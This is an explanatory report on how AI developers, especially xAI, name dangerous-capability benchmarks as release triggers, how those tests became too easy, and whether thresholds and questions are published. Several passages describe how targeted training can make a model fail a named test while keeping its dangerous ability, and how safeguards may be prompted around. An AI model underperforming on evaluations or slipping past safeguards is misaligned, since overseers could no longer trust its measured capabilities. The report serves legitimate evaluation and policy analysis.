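# Naming the benchmarks used to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and what happens when the tests become too easy

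## What it means to name a benchmark as a release trigger

A release trigger is a rule that an AI developer sets for itself in advance. It specifies a test, a threshold score, and the action the company will take if a model crosses that threshold, such as adding protections or holding the model back. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models by their scores. Most benchmarks cover harmless skills like mathematics or programming. This report concerns benchmarks such as WMDP, VCT, LAB-Bench and Cybench, which stand in for skills that could help somebody cause mass deaths or cripple a power grid.

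Developers publish such rules in a safety framework, a policy that says how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have followed. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but are now partly required by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit both (OpenAI, 2026).

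Neither of those provisions requires a named benchmark, and most developers don't offer one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that only xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and a smaller developer called Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. The usual threshold is a written description of what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it can give meaningful help to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. (OpenAI was preparing another version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).) A benchmark score leaves much less to the company's judgement than a description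 like that, and an outsider who can run the test can check it. But the score only shows how a model did on a test, while the description covers something that could happen in the world.

### What the tests are trying to find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause large-scale harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says evaluators need to know how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, and warns against treating the evaluation as a search for impressive skills. The same model helps a state with a weapons laboratory and a lone amateur in different ways, because they start with very different resources. For example, the model can explain uranium enrichment to the amateur, but the amateur still lacks the centrifuges to do it.

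The evaluator's question is always about what a person could do with a model's help, but a benchmark usually tests the model alone. Any benchmark score used to answer that question is therefore a proxy. The P in WMDP, one of the best-known tests, stands for "proxy".

### From a score to an action

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It has a table of inexpensive benchmarks, with a blank for each threshold and reference scores from human experts or earlier models to help the developer choose it. On ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench about repairing faulty laboratory instructions, human experts got 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 57.4%. The developer picks a threshold well below these scores. If its model stays below every benchmark threshold and a set of general-ability scores, and has no special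 training on biological or chemical data, the developer treats it as safe to release with respect to catastrophic risk. If the model exceeds any of these thresholds or scores, the developer has to start more intensive evaluations and adopt whatever protections the results call for.

That is a mild action. Crossing the line shows only that the cheap tests can no longer establish that the model is safe, not that it is dangerous. Other frameworks attach heavier consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework bars the release of a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it halts further development until the company has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. A developer could tie a benchmark score to any of these actions, but a score that justifies more testing may not justify stopping a training run.

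METR also distinguishes two scores that a developer might set for the same test. An early-warning threshold is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of the score that a model with the ability would get. If a model scores between the two, the developer can't tell from the score whether it has the ability. A commitment that gives a single figure should specify which of the two it is.

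### Ability and safeguards

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain topics. A model can be capable of helping someone grow a virus and still refuse to do so. Developers can therefore set a trigger on what the model can do or on how often its safeguards let a dangerous request through.

People often confuse triggers on safeguards with triggers on dangerous capabilities, and xAI's documents make this easy to do. In August 2025, xAI made release conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from an internal set that it built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (xAI, 2025). This is a trigger on safeguards. The same document names several benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill but gives no threshold for any of them. The threshold for restricted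 queries appears two pages after those benchmarks, so a hurried reader may well assume that it applies to them.

An earlier draft went further and merged the two. In February 2025 xAI (2025) listed example thresholds for its capability benchmarks, including 65% on the biology part of WMDP, and said its safeguards were adequate only if Grok scored within those limits. But a multiple-choice knowledge test can't measure safeguards unless the model takes it with them switched on. A refusal would then presumably count as a wrong answer, so a low score could reflect either ignorance or refusals that a clever prompt could soon get around. With the safeguards off, the 65% limit would have barred any model that knew as much as GPT-4, which was nearly two years old at the time and had scored 82.2%. The draft doesn't specify whether the safeguards should be on or off. Anyone writing a trigger can avoid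 this ambiguity by stating whether the score comes from the model with or without its safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company presents evidence on its safeguards in dedicated reports, separate from its capability findings, and an internal advisory group reads both before recommending for or against release. The separation matters because safeguards and capabilities can change independently. A new model may refuse more reliably than the last one and also be far more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals.

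### Why a fail tells more than a pass

For some years, these tests were used mainly to rule out dangerous abilities, by concluding from a low score that a model lacked them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. A model that can't pass a biology quiz seems unlikely to be able to help with a bioweapon.

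*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety arguments of this kind often rest on. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't do harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive. METR asks that any single task be a real prerequisite for the dangerous capability, so that an AI unable to do it "very likely lacks the capability". It also asks that the model fail the task robustly, even when people try hard to get it to succeed.

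A written driving test works the same way if it is used to rule out the ability to win a motor race. Someone who fails because they don't know which pedal is the brake is very unlikely to win one. A pass is much less informative, because many people who can't race would also pass. Even a fail is informative only if the questions test knowledge that a racing driver needs, since a champion from abroad could fail on questions about local parking rules.

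Luca Righetti, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), applies this logic to a series of increasingly difficult biology tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute had commissioned questions whose answers a search engine wouldn't turn up, and the best models did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look up anything online. That tested only knowledge, and laboratory work also takes planning and adjustment, so the research organisation FutureHouse gave models failed lab protocols to troubleshoot. The models did far worse than PhD-level researchers, which would reassure a developer. But suppose next year's model passes that test as well. A novice using it may still not know what to ask, or may contaminate the pipette. The next step would be a study with novices in a real laboratory, and sceptics would find objections to that too. Righetti calls this a "weird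 one-directionality": a model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. He worries that developers will keep moving to slightly harder tests until a dangerous model arrives, and will then have no test whose result would persuade anyone to take costly action.

A commenter on the post thought it overstated the difficulty of using a pipette. They had learned to use one as a high-school intern, and they said plenty of people with extremist views have science degrees. This is a fair point. If the remaining practical obstacles are small, a model that passes the written test has removed most of the difficulty, and a pass is more worrying. The test can't show how small those obstacles are, because it doesn't measure them.

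By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said it was in this position, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't enough to argue that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get clearer evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were out before such studies finished. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Requiring extra safeguards seems the right sort of action to attach to an easy test, because a pass removes the developer's evidence of safety even if it doesn't prove danger.

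### Saturated tests and overly easy tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test is too easy when a model can pass it without having the dangerous ability it is meant to measure. The two problems often occur together, which is probably why people treat them as one.

Whether a test is saturated is a separate question from whether passing it requires the skill of concern. If everyone in a driving class gets 49 or 50 out of 50 on the written test, the test is saturated. The examiner could replace the questions with obscure points of traffic law until the best candidate got 40%. The test would no longer be saturated, but doing well on it still wouldn't require anyone to drive fast. With a timed lap, every professional racing driver may beat the time limit, so the lap can't rank them, but passing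 it still requires being able to race.

VCT, a set of questions on practical virology, was still far from saturated after models had overtaken human experts. In the reference scores that xAI collected, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%, which left almost two thirds of the marks to gain. These scores don't show whether a model could also guide a beginner through the laboratory work. If it couldn't, a threshold set at the experts' level was too easy to reach, however hard the questions were.

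Replacing a saturated quiz with a harder one lets the developer rank its models again, but it doesn't by itself make a pass better evidence of danger. As Transformer puts it, models that max out a benchmark aren't necessarily dangerous, but developers then need some other way to show that they are not.

### What can distort a score, and what can supplement it

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers need it to rule out a dangerous capability, because a low score after a weak attempt shows very little. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers mostly don't test the versions that matter most, those specially trained to bring out a dangerous skill, and so underestimate the risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included a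 commitment on elicitation. The xAI and Magic frameworks, which relied most on scores, did not.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores, whereas weak elicitation lowers them, so contamination typically causes false alarms.

In red teaming, skilled people make open-ended attempts to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards. This can reveal problems that a fixed set of questions would miss, but Bengio and colleagues caution that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

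Unlike a benchmark that tests a model alone, an uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. CSIS reports two trials with very different results. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task.

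A holistic evaluation weighs all of this evidence together with the benchmark scores. xAI (2026) adopted this approach in June 2026, when it stopped naming its benchmarks and switched to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

Anyone who has to write or judge a release trigger faces several decisions, in roughly this order. The first is how much to publish, and the best guide is the experience of developers that have already named their tests. The next decisions are which tests to use, where to set the threshold, and under what conditions the model takes the test. Once models start to pass, someone has to recognise when a test no longer distinguishes between them, or never required the dangerous ability, and decide what to do about a public commitment that still names it. The last decision is which other evidence to add and how much weight to give it against the score.

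## Which developers have named their tests, and what became of the lists

METR found only two developers whose frameworks relied heavily on benchmark scores, and xAI left much the fuller record of the two. Between February 2025 and June 2026 it published five versions of its framework. The first two were drafts with named tests and example thresholds. The next two kept most of the names but dropped the thresholds, and the last has neither. (xAI is now part of SpaceX and does business as SpaceXAI, the name on its most recent documents.)

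### Six tests and six example thresholds

xAI dated its first draft 10 February 2025. A second draft kept the same table of tests and mainly added an exception for information that anyone can find with an internet search. In both, xAI wrote each threshold as a placeholder, "X%", followed by an example figure.

| Test | What the model has to do | Example threshold | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
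| VCT | Answer questions with images about practical virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA (part of LAB-Bench) | Choose the right repair for a faulty lab protocol | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake in a lab protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
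| Cybench | Solve professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024, with ten attempts |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Every example threshold is lower than the reference score beside it, as a cautious developer would want for an early warning. But existing models had already passed at least five of the six thresholds. xAI's own reference scores show this for VCT, Cybench and both parts of WMDP, and GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA, which METR lists in its template, is also above the threshold. For BioLP-bench, xAI gave only a human score.

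The limits make more sense if they apply to a model with its safeguards switched on, though the draft didn't say whether they do. One of the safeguards xAI was considering, called circuit breakers, interrupts the internal patterns that lead to hazardous output and could plausibly lower a WMDP score. Still, this reading of the limits is a guess about what xAI meant.

A smaller problem is that xAI described BioLP-bench as open-ended in one place and as multiple-choice in the table. The format matters because a model can reach the example threshold of 20% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with five options, whereas the same score on an open-ended test would show some ability.

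The commitments in the drafts were not very firm. They covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI put off choosing the benchmarks and setting the thresholds until a later version. xAI also left room to release a model that did badly on one benchmark if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for example a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers. It promised an update within three months, but the next version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the first draft.

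The table still counts in xAI's favour because its figures were specific enough for an outsider to judge, even though they were provisional and most of them look badly chosen.

### The names without the numbers

In August 2025 xAI dropped LAB-Bench and kept VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench. It now used these tests, which it had previously only "intended" to do, but it set no threshold for any of the four. As described earlier, the release criterion for biology and chemistry was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The only other release criterion was for honesty. The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

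For biology, xAI set a threshold only for an internal test that outsiders couldn't run, and not for the tests they could run. It set no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. Instead it relied on third-party assessments, in which its models performed below a human professional at realistic hacking, and on training its models to refuse.

xAI added that it planned to set more thresholds "tied to other benchmarks". In December 2025 xAI repeated that sentence word for word, along with the four tests and both criteria. The December version was written to comply with California's new law, and its main changes are of that kind. For instance, it adopts the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, where xAI's own had started at more than 100 deaths. The list of tests seems to have received less attention. In the description of BioLP-bench,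 a footnote and a page number from the August document sit in the middle of a sentence.

In June 2026, xAI removed the names of its benchmarks. It now says only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for biological and similar weapons, and that it uses unnamed sets of benchmarks for hacking and for loss of control. It also dropped the 1-in-20 criterion and the MASK criterion. xAI still requires evaluation before public release and still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but it publishes no figures for them. An outsider could perhaps establish that xAI had assessed a model, but xAI decides whether the model passed.

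The framework gives no reason for the change. One reason may be that xAI rebuilt the document around the EU's Code of Practice, whose terms it borrows throughout and which asks for a broader process than running a few benchmarks. Another may be that the old assumptions were no longer true. Six months after citing evidence that its models were weaker at hacking than a professional, xAI wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift in reconnaissance, exploit development, operational planning". That is a good reason to revise the framework, but not obviously a reason to publish fewer numbers.

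The June text was still the current one in August, when the company cited it in the documentation for Grok 4.6.

### What Grok scored

The tests continued, and their results appear in model cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the August framework, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out a year later. The company removed the model's safeguards for all the scores below, so the scores measure what the model can do rather than what it would do for a customer.

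| Test | Example threshold, February 2025 | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 60% and 71%, text-only questions | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 87% and 88% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | Not reported | 79.6%, open-ended version |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% and 44% | Not reported |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% | Not reported |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 79% | 90.1% |

Where Grok 4 has two scores, the first is for the version sold to developers and the second is for the consumer app. The rows aren't perfectly comparable. For example, xAI left out VCT's image questions for Grok 4, and the Cybench reference score of 35% comes from a test that allowed ten attempts.

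Even so, every score is above the example threshold, and both models' VCT scores are at least four times it. If the draft's figures had been binding limits on capability, xAI could not have released either model. xAI broke no promise by releasing them, since the figures were examples and the August framework had dropped them without replacement. But anyone who took the draft's 15% on VCT as a rough guide to what would worry xAI would have been badly misled.

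Grok 4 beat the human expert scores on both VCT and BioLP-bench. In response, xAI called biology the model's area of highest concern and put filters for biological and chemical weapons topics on all its products. A sensible release trigger would have required roughly the same measures, but xAI adopted them by its own judgement and could have decided not to.

SpaceXAI describes its biology and chemistry tests of Grok 4.6 as "safety-threshold evaluations" under its framework, the FAIF, and reports that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications. The public framework it cites is the June text, which contains no such thresholds, though they presumably exist inside the company. A threshold for WMDP-Bio would have to be above 90%, at least 25 points higher than the draft's example, and one for VCT would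 have to be above 67.4%, three times what expert virologists scored. Those numbers might be defensible, but readers can't tell because the company has published the model's scores and its own conclusion without the thresholds.

The list of tests has also changed. The framework still named Cybench and BioLP-bench in December 2025, but the Grok 4.6 card omits both. xAI replaced Cybench with CyberGym, where the model reproduces known software vulnerabilities (79.7%), and CVE-Bench, where it attacks real web applications in a sealed environment (39.8%). LAB-Bench, which xAI had dropped from the framework, is back in the card. These changes may all be improvements, but they make it hard to follow a trend, and nothing obliges the company to keep any of the current tests next time.

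A newer model can score lower than its predecessor on the same test, which should worry anyone setting a threshold. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6, which its developer calls its most capable model to date, scored 79.6%. The older model would have crossed an 80% threshold, but the newer one would not. The WMDP-Chem score also fell, from 87.3% to 85.3%, while the VCT score rose slightly. The ProtocolQA score probably depends on things other than the ability to fix laboratory protocols, since Grok is unlikely to have lost that ability between versions.

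Outsiders have also had to wait for the scores. Grok 4 was already on sale when Nolan (2025) wrote about it in mid-July, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but its model card is dated 20 August. When scores are published after a launch, nobody outside the company can use them to object beforehand that the model has crossed a release threshold.

### Whether the safeguards hold

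Once Grok 4 outscored the virologists, the argument that it was safe to release depended on its safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes this point about four developers and criticizes xAI. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their protections against biological misuse, with decent evidence that they worked, but xAI had announced "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

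The criticism looks fair for Grok 4. Its model card reports that the model answered almost none of a broad set of criminal requests and had a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK, just under the 50% limit. But the card gives no result for the restricted biology and chemistry queries, the only test in that area with a release criterion. xAI published the criterion and the card on the same day, but a reader of both couldn't tell whether the model had met it.

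The company has published much more since then, and the later results are the best evidence for its approach. It gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and they corroborated the company's findings on hacking ability. The biotechnology company LatchBio tested how the model handles dangerous biology with 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but hide a hazard in the attached data or behind a misleading file name. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these tasks, completed 64.8% of the routine tasks mixed in with them, and was the only model tested to score above 50% on both.

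Grok 4.6 came first but still failed to refuse about four in ten of the hazardous tasks. In the company's internal tests, which gave very different figures, it refused 100% of one set of dangerous biology queries and 90.7% of another set, made up of the most sensitive questions a legitimate researcher might ask.

If the old criterion of fewer than 1 in 20 were still in force, Grok 4.6 would meet it on the first internal set, miss it on the second, and miss it by a wide margin on LatchBio's tasks. The three tests contain different kinds of requests, and a model arguably shouldn't refuse everything in the second set. But a framework could describe all three as "restricted biology queries". The strictness of a 5% limit depends on the questions used, which is a strong reason to name the test as well as the number.

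SpaceXAI also considers excessive refusal "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because it hinders people trying to detect outbreaks. That would explain some reluctance to commit to a limit on only one kind of error. A developer with this worry could publish two limits, one for dangerous requests answered and one for harmless requests refused. LatchBio's paired design already measures both rates.

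Changing a test can have the same effect as changing a threshold. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI replaced MASK with a corrected version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and the model's dishonesty rate was 1.9%. The correction sounds reasonable, but it means readers can't compare 1.9% with Grok 4's 43% to measure how much more honest the model has become.

The emphasis on safeguards has continued. In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) relays the company's claim that its September model set records for blocking malicious requests on the LatchBio and HackerBench tests. HackerBench is the company's own test, so outsiders have to take that record on trust.

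### Where other developers name their tests

Magic, the other developer in METR's comparison that relied on scores, tied its trigger to a coding benchmark. Such a test measures general ability. A small company can use it to judge when its models have become good enough to need dangerous-capability evaluations, but it can't replace those evaluations.

The larger developers name their tests mostly in their model cards (many call them system cards), not in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what each company had reported, shows that Anthropic published results on Cybench, CyberGym and 23 private hacking challenges it had developed with the security firm Irregular. Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any level, so no score on these tests would have committed the company to anything.

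Naming a test in a model card therefore has a different value from naming it in a framework. The card is good evidence of what the company looked at, but the company writes it after seeing the scores and usually after deciding to release the model. It writes the framework before testing, so naming a test and a threshold there can embarrass it later, which is most of the value of doing so. xAI has moved from naming tests with thresholds in its framework to naming tests in its model cards. Its cards now disclose more test results than they did in 2025, but the company has committed itself to less.

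Even a developer that wanted to move the other way would find the cards awkward to copy from. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort (how much thinking the model does before it answers). A curve is more informative than a single score, but a framework that promised action at 50% would also have to specify the level of reasoning effort.

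## Deciding how much to publish

A developer with a release trigger can decide separately whether to publish the test's name, its questions, the threshold, the testing method and the scores. xAI's first draft had names and example thresholds but left the method unclear, while the Grok 4.6 model card has names and scores but no thresholds. A reader can't tell from either document whether a model has crossed the developer's own threshold, because that takes the name, threshold, method and score together. The questions can stay private, though the reader then has to trust whoever ran the test.

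| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whether other developers use the same test, and what critics think of it | The company may keep an outdated test to avoid seeming to break a promise |
| Questions | Whether the answers are right and the skill is relevant; anyone can run the test | The questions get into training data, and some of the answers may help an attacker |
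| Threshold | Whether it looks sensible beside the reference scores, and whether the company later moves it | Readers may treat a rough estimate as a precise boundary between safe and dangerous |
| Testing method | Whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the safeguards were on | The most effective prompts and tools may show others how to get dangerous help |
| Scores | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and how it compares with others | A ranking may show attackers which model to use |

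The threshold is probably the safest of these to disclose, since a single number is of almost no use to somebody planning an attack. A developer that set its own threshold could adjust its model to land just below it whether or not it publishes the number, because it already knows the number. It also knows the name of the test and, if it runs the test itself, the questions.

Keeping a self-imposed trigger secret therefore can't stop a company from gaming its own rule. It only keeps information from the public, rival developers and attackers. If somebody else writes and runs the test, secrecy can also keep the questions from the developer.

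### Reasons to name the test

Readers can compare what two companies' models know about practical virology if both companies report VCT scores, but not if each uses its own internal test. A useful comparison also requires knowing how each company ran the test, because tests with the same name can differ. xAI, for example, used a text-only version of VCT.

Outsiders can also repeat a named test if they can get the questions. They usually test the version on sale, whose refusals can lower its score, so an outside score below the developer's own proves little. A much higher score is a serious warning, because it suggests that the developer didn't get the model's best performance. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), so outsiders can remove its safeguards and do the whole test properly.

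Finally, publishing a threshold lets readers see later changes to it. They can tell that any limit xAI now sets on VCT is far above its first example only because xAI published that example. Publishing it didn't prevent the change, but it does let journalists and regulators ask for the reason.

### Leaked questions and targeted training

The usual objection to publishing questions is contamination, which can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model has the skill to answer 40% of a test's questions, but 30% of the questions leaked into its training data with their answers, which it memorised. If the leaked questions are no harder or easier than the rest, it will score 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%. If the trigger is a score of 50%, the model will set it off without having the ability that score is meant to indicate.

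This is a false alarm, which is tolerable when the trigger leads to more testing or extra safeguards, because it only costs money and perhaps causes some delay. Contamination doesn't weaken the evidence from a low score. If anything, it makes that evidence stronger, because the model failed even with some of the answers in its training data.

Contamination can still make people too confident in less direct ways. If a developer sets its threshold by the score of an earlier, contaminated model, the threshold will be too high. A company that has had several false alarms may also dismiss a real one as contamination. On a test of safeguards, contamination can exaggerate a model's safety rather than its capabilities, because the model can learn to refuse the particular dangerous requests that leaked.

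Training against a capability test lowers the score. Suppose a second model can answer 70% of the questions, but its developer has trained it to refuse or fail half of those. It scores 35%, below the same 50% threshold, even though it is much more capable than the first model. This false reassurance is the more dangerous mistake, because the developer releases the model without the protections its real ability calls for.

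The developer needn't be cheating, since removing dangerous knowledge from a model is a respectable safety measure, and WMDP was designed partly to measure it. The problem arises when the training removes the answers to the test but leaves most of the underlying ability in place or easy to restore.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses. The retrained model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID virus that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the data isn't enough to prevent this sort of retraining.

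The evidence applies only loosely to chatbots. Evo 2's developers were filtering data rather than training against a named test, and the restored ability was modest. The study matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain. Still, it suggests that a developer should be slow to assume a low score after narrow removal is permanent.

A developer can check for both distortions by keeping private a set of questions that test the same skills at similar difficulty, then comparing the model's scores on the private set and the named test. If the model does far better on the named test, contamination is the likely reason. If it does far worse, somebody has probably trained it to refuse or fail that test's questions. The developer can also test a version of the model from before the refusal training, and try to restore the missing ability with further training.

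When a test is a company's own trigger, I doubt that naming it makes training against it much more likely, since the company knows the test anyway.

 

When the whole industry adopts a test, every developer has the same target and the same reason to do well on it. But outsiders can only catch a company training against its test if they know which test it is.

### Attackers and outdated tests

How much a disclosure helps malicious users depends on what is disclosed. The name of a virology test reveals little beyond the fact that practical virology matters for biological weapons, which anyone planning an attack would already know. A set of solved laboratory problems could serve as a partial manual, which is a good reason to restrict the questions and answers. Scores carry a risk somewhere in between, because they could direct an attacker to the most capable model or the one with the weakest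 safeguards, though a determined attacker can also find that out by trying several models. Publishing scores also puts pressure on the developer that comes last.

The other objection is that a company may feel bound to a test that no longer provides useful information. It can keep running the test for appearances, or drop it, as xAI did with Cybench, and appear to be hiding something. A company can avoid most of this embarrassment by stating, when it names a test, the conditions for replacing it.

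### A public name with private questions

A developer can publish a benchmark's name, method, threshold and scores but keep the questions private, because most of the harm comes from releasing the questions, while the other details provide most of the accountability. VCT's makers also restrict access to their questions.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, applies this approach to 17 benchmarks and has 78 model reports. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results by name, but keeps the questions private "so they stay out of training data".

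Its biology and chemistry benchmarks measure safeguards. Leaked questions would make a model look safer than it is, so keeping them private matters more than it would on a capability test. Each score is the chance that a single attempt to get around the safeguards succeeds. On the biology benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9%, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2%. If a developer had promised to stay below 3% on this test, anyone could check the published score without seeing the questions. A commitment triggered by a model's capabilities would need a different test, because this one measures only safeguards.

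Outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good, and they have to trust the tester's independence. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, which seems necessary because one of the models in its results carries the company's own Cygnet label. The developer may also see the questions, since it can record what a tester asks a model through its servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and the tester can replace some of them each year.

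When a tester replaces questions, readers may not notice that the test has changed. Gray Swan keeps a public changelog and gives at least one of its benchmarks a version number. A tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can't work out the questions from the hash, but an auditor who later sees the file can confirm that it is the one the tester used.

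### A classified test: Executive Order 14409

The US government has gone much further towards secrecy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

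The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence.

This has the parts of a release trigger (a test, a threshold and an action), but the government sets it. Keeping the questions secret therefore has a benefit that it wouldn't have for a company's own rule. The developer can't train against questions it has never seen, and hackers can't use them to learn which attacks the NSA is most worried about.

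Those are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker ones to hide the threshold. The order describes the process as classified but doesn't expressly say the same of the threshold. It also provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The administration has so far published almost nothing. On 3 August a White House official said that the tests were final but gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. A day later, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would see the details.

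Some of the contents leaked anyway. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. If this account is right, publishing the framework might reveal less about the threshold than campaigners hope, because any figures may be in the classified process instead.

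Either way, developers outside the meetings are left with much the same uncertainty. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. She points to export controls, where for decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under its rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

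The analogy supports treating the threshold and the questions as separate choices, but it is imperfect because a manufacturer knows a key length from its own design, while a developer has to test its model to learn how well it can hack. A public threshold therefore does little to help a developer predict the result of a secret test. De Mooy suggests adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, to the classified tests. She concedes that computing power is a poor definition of risk, since further training can change what a model does without using much more of it.

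The scores may be secret too. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The lawsuit and a proposal for outside testers

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to enforce the request. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement.

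A week later, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories include both Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which rarely agree. The coalition argues that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

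*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first release of documents as 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out.

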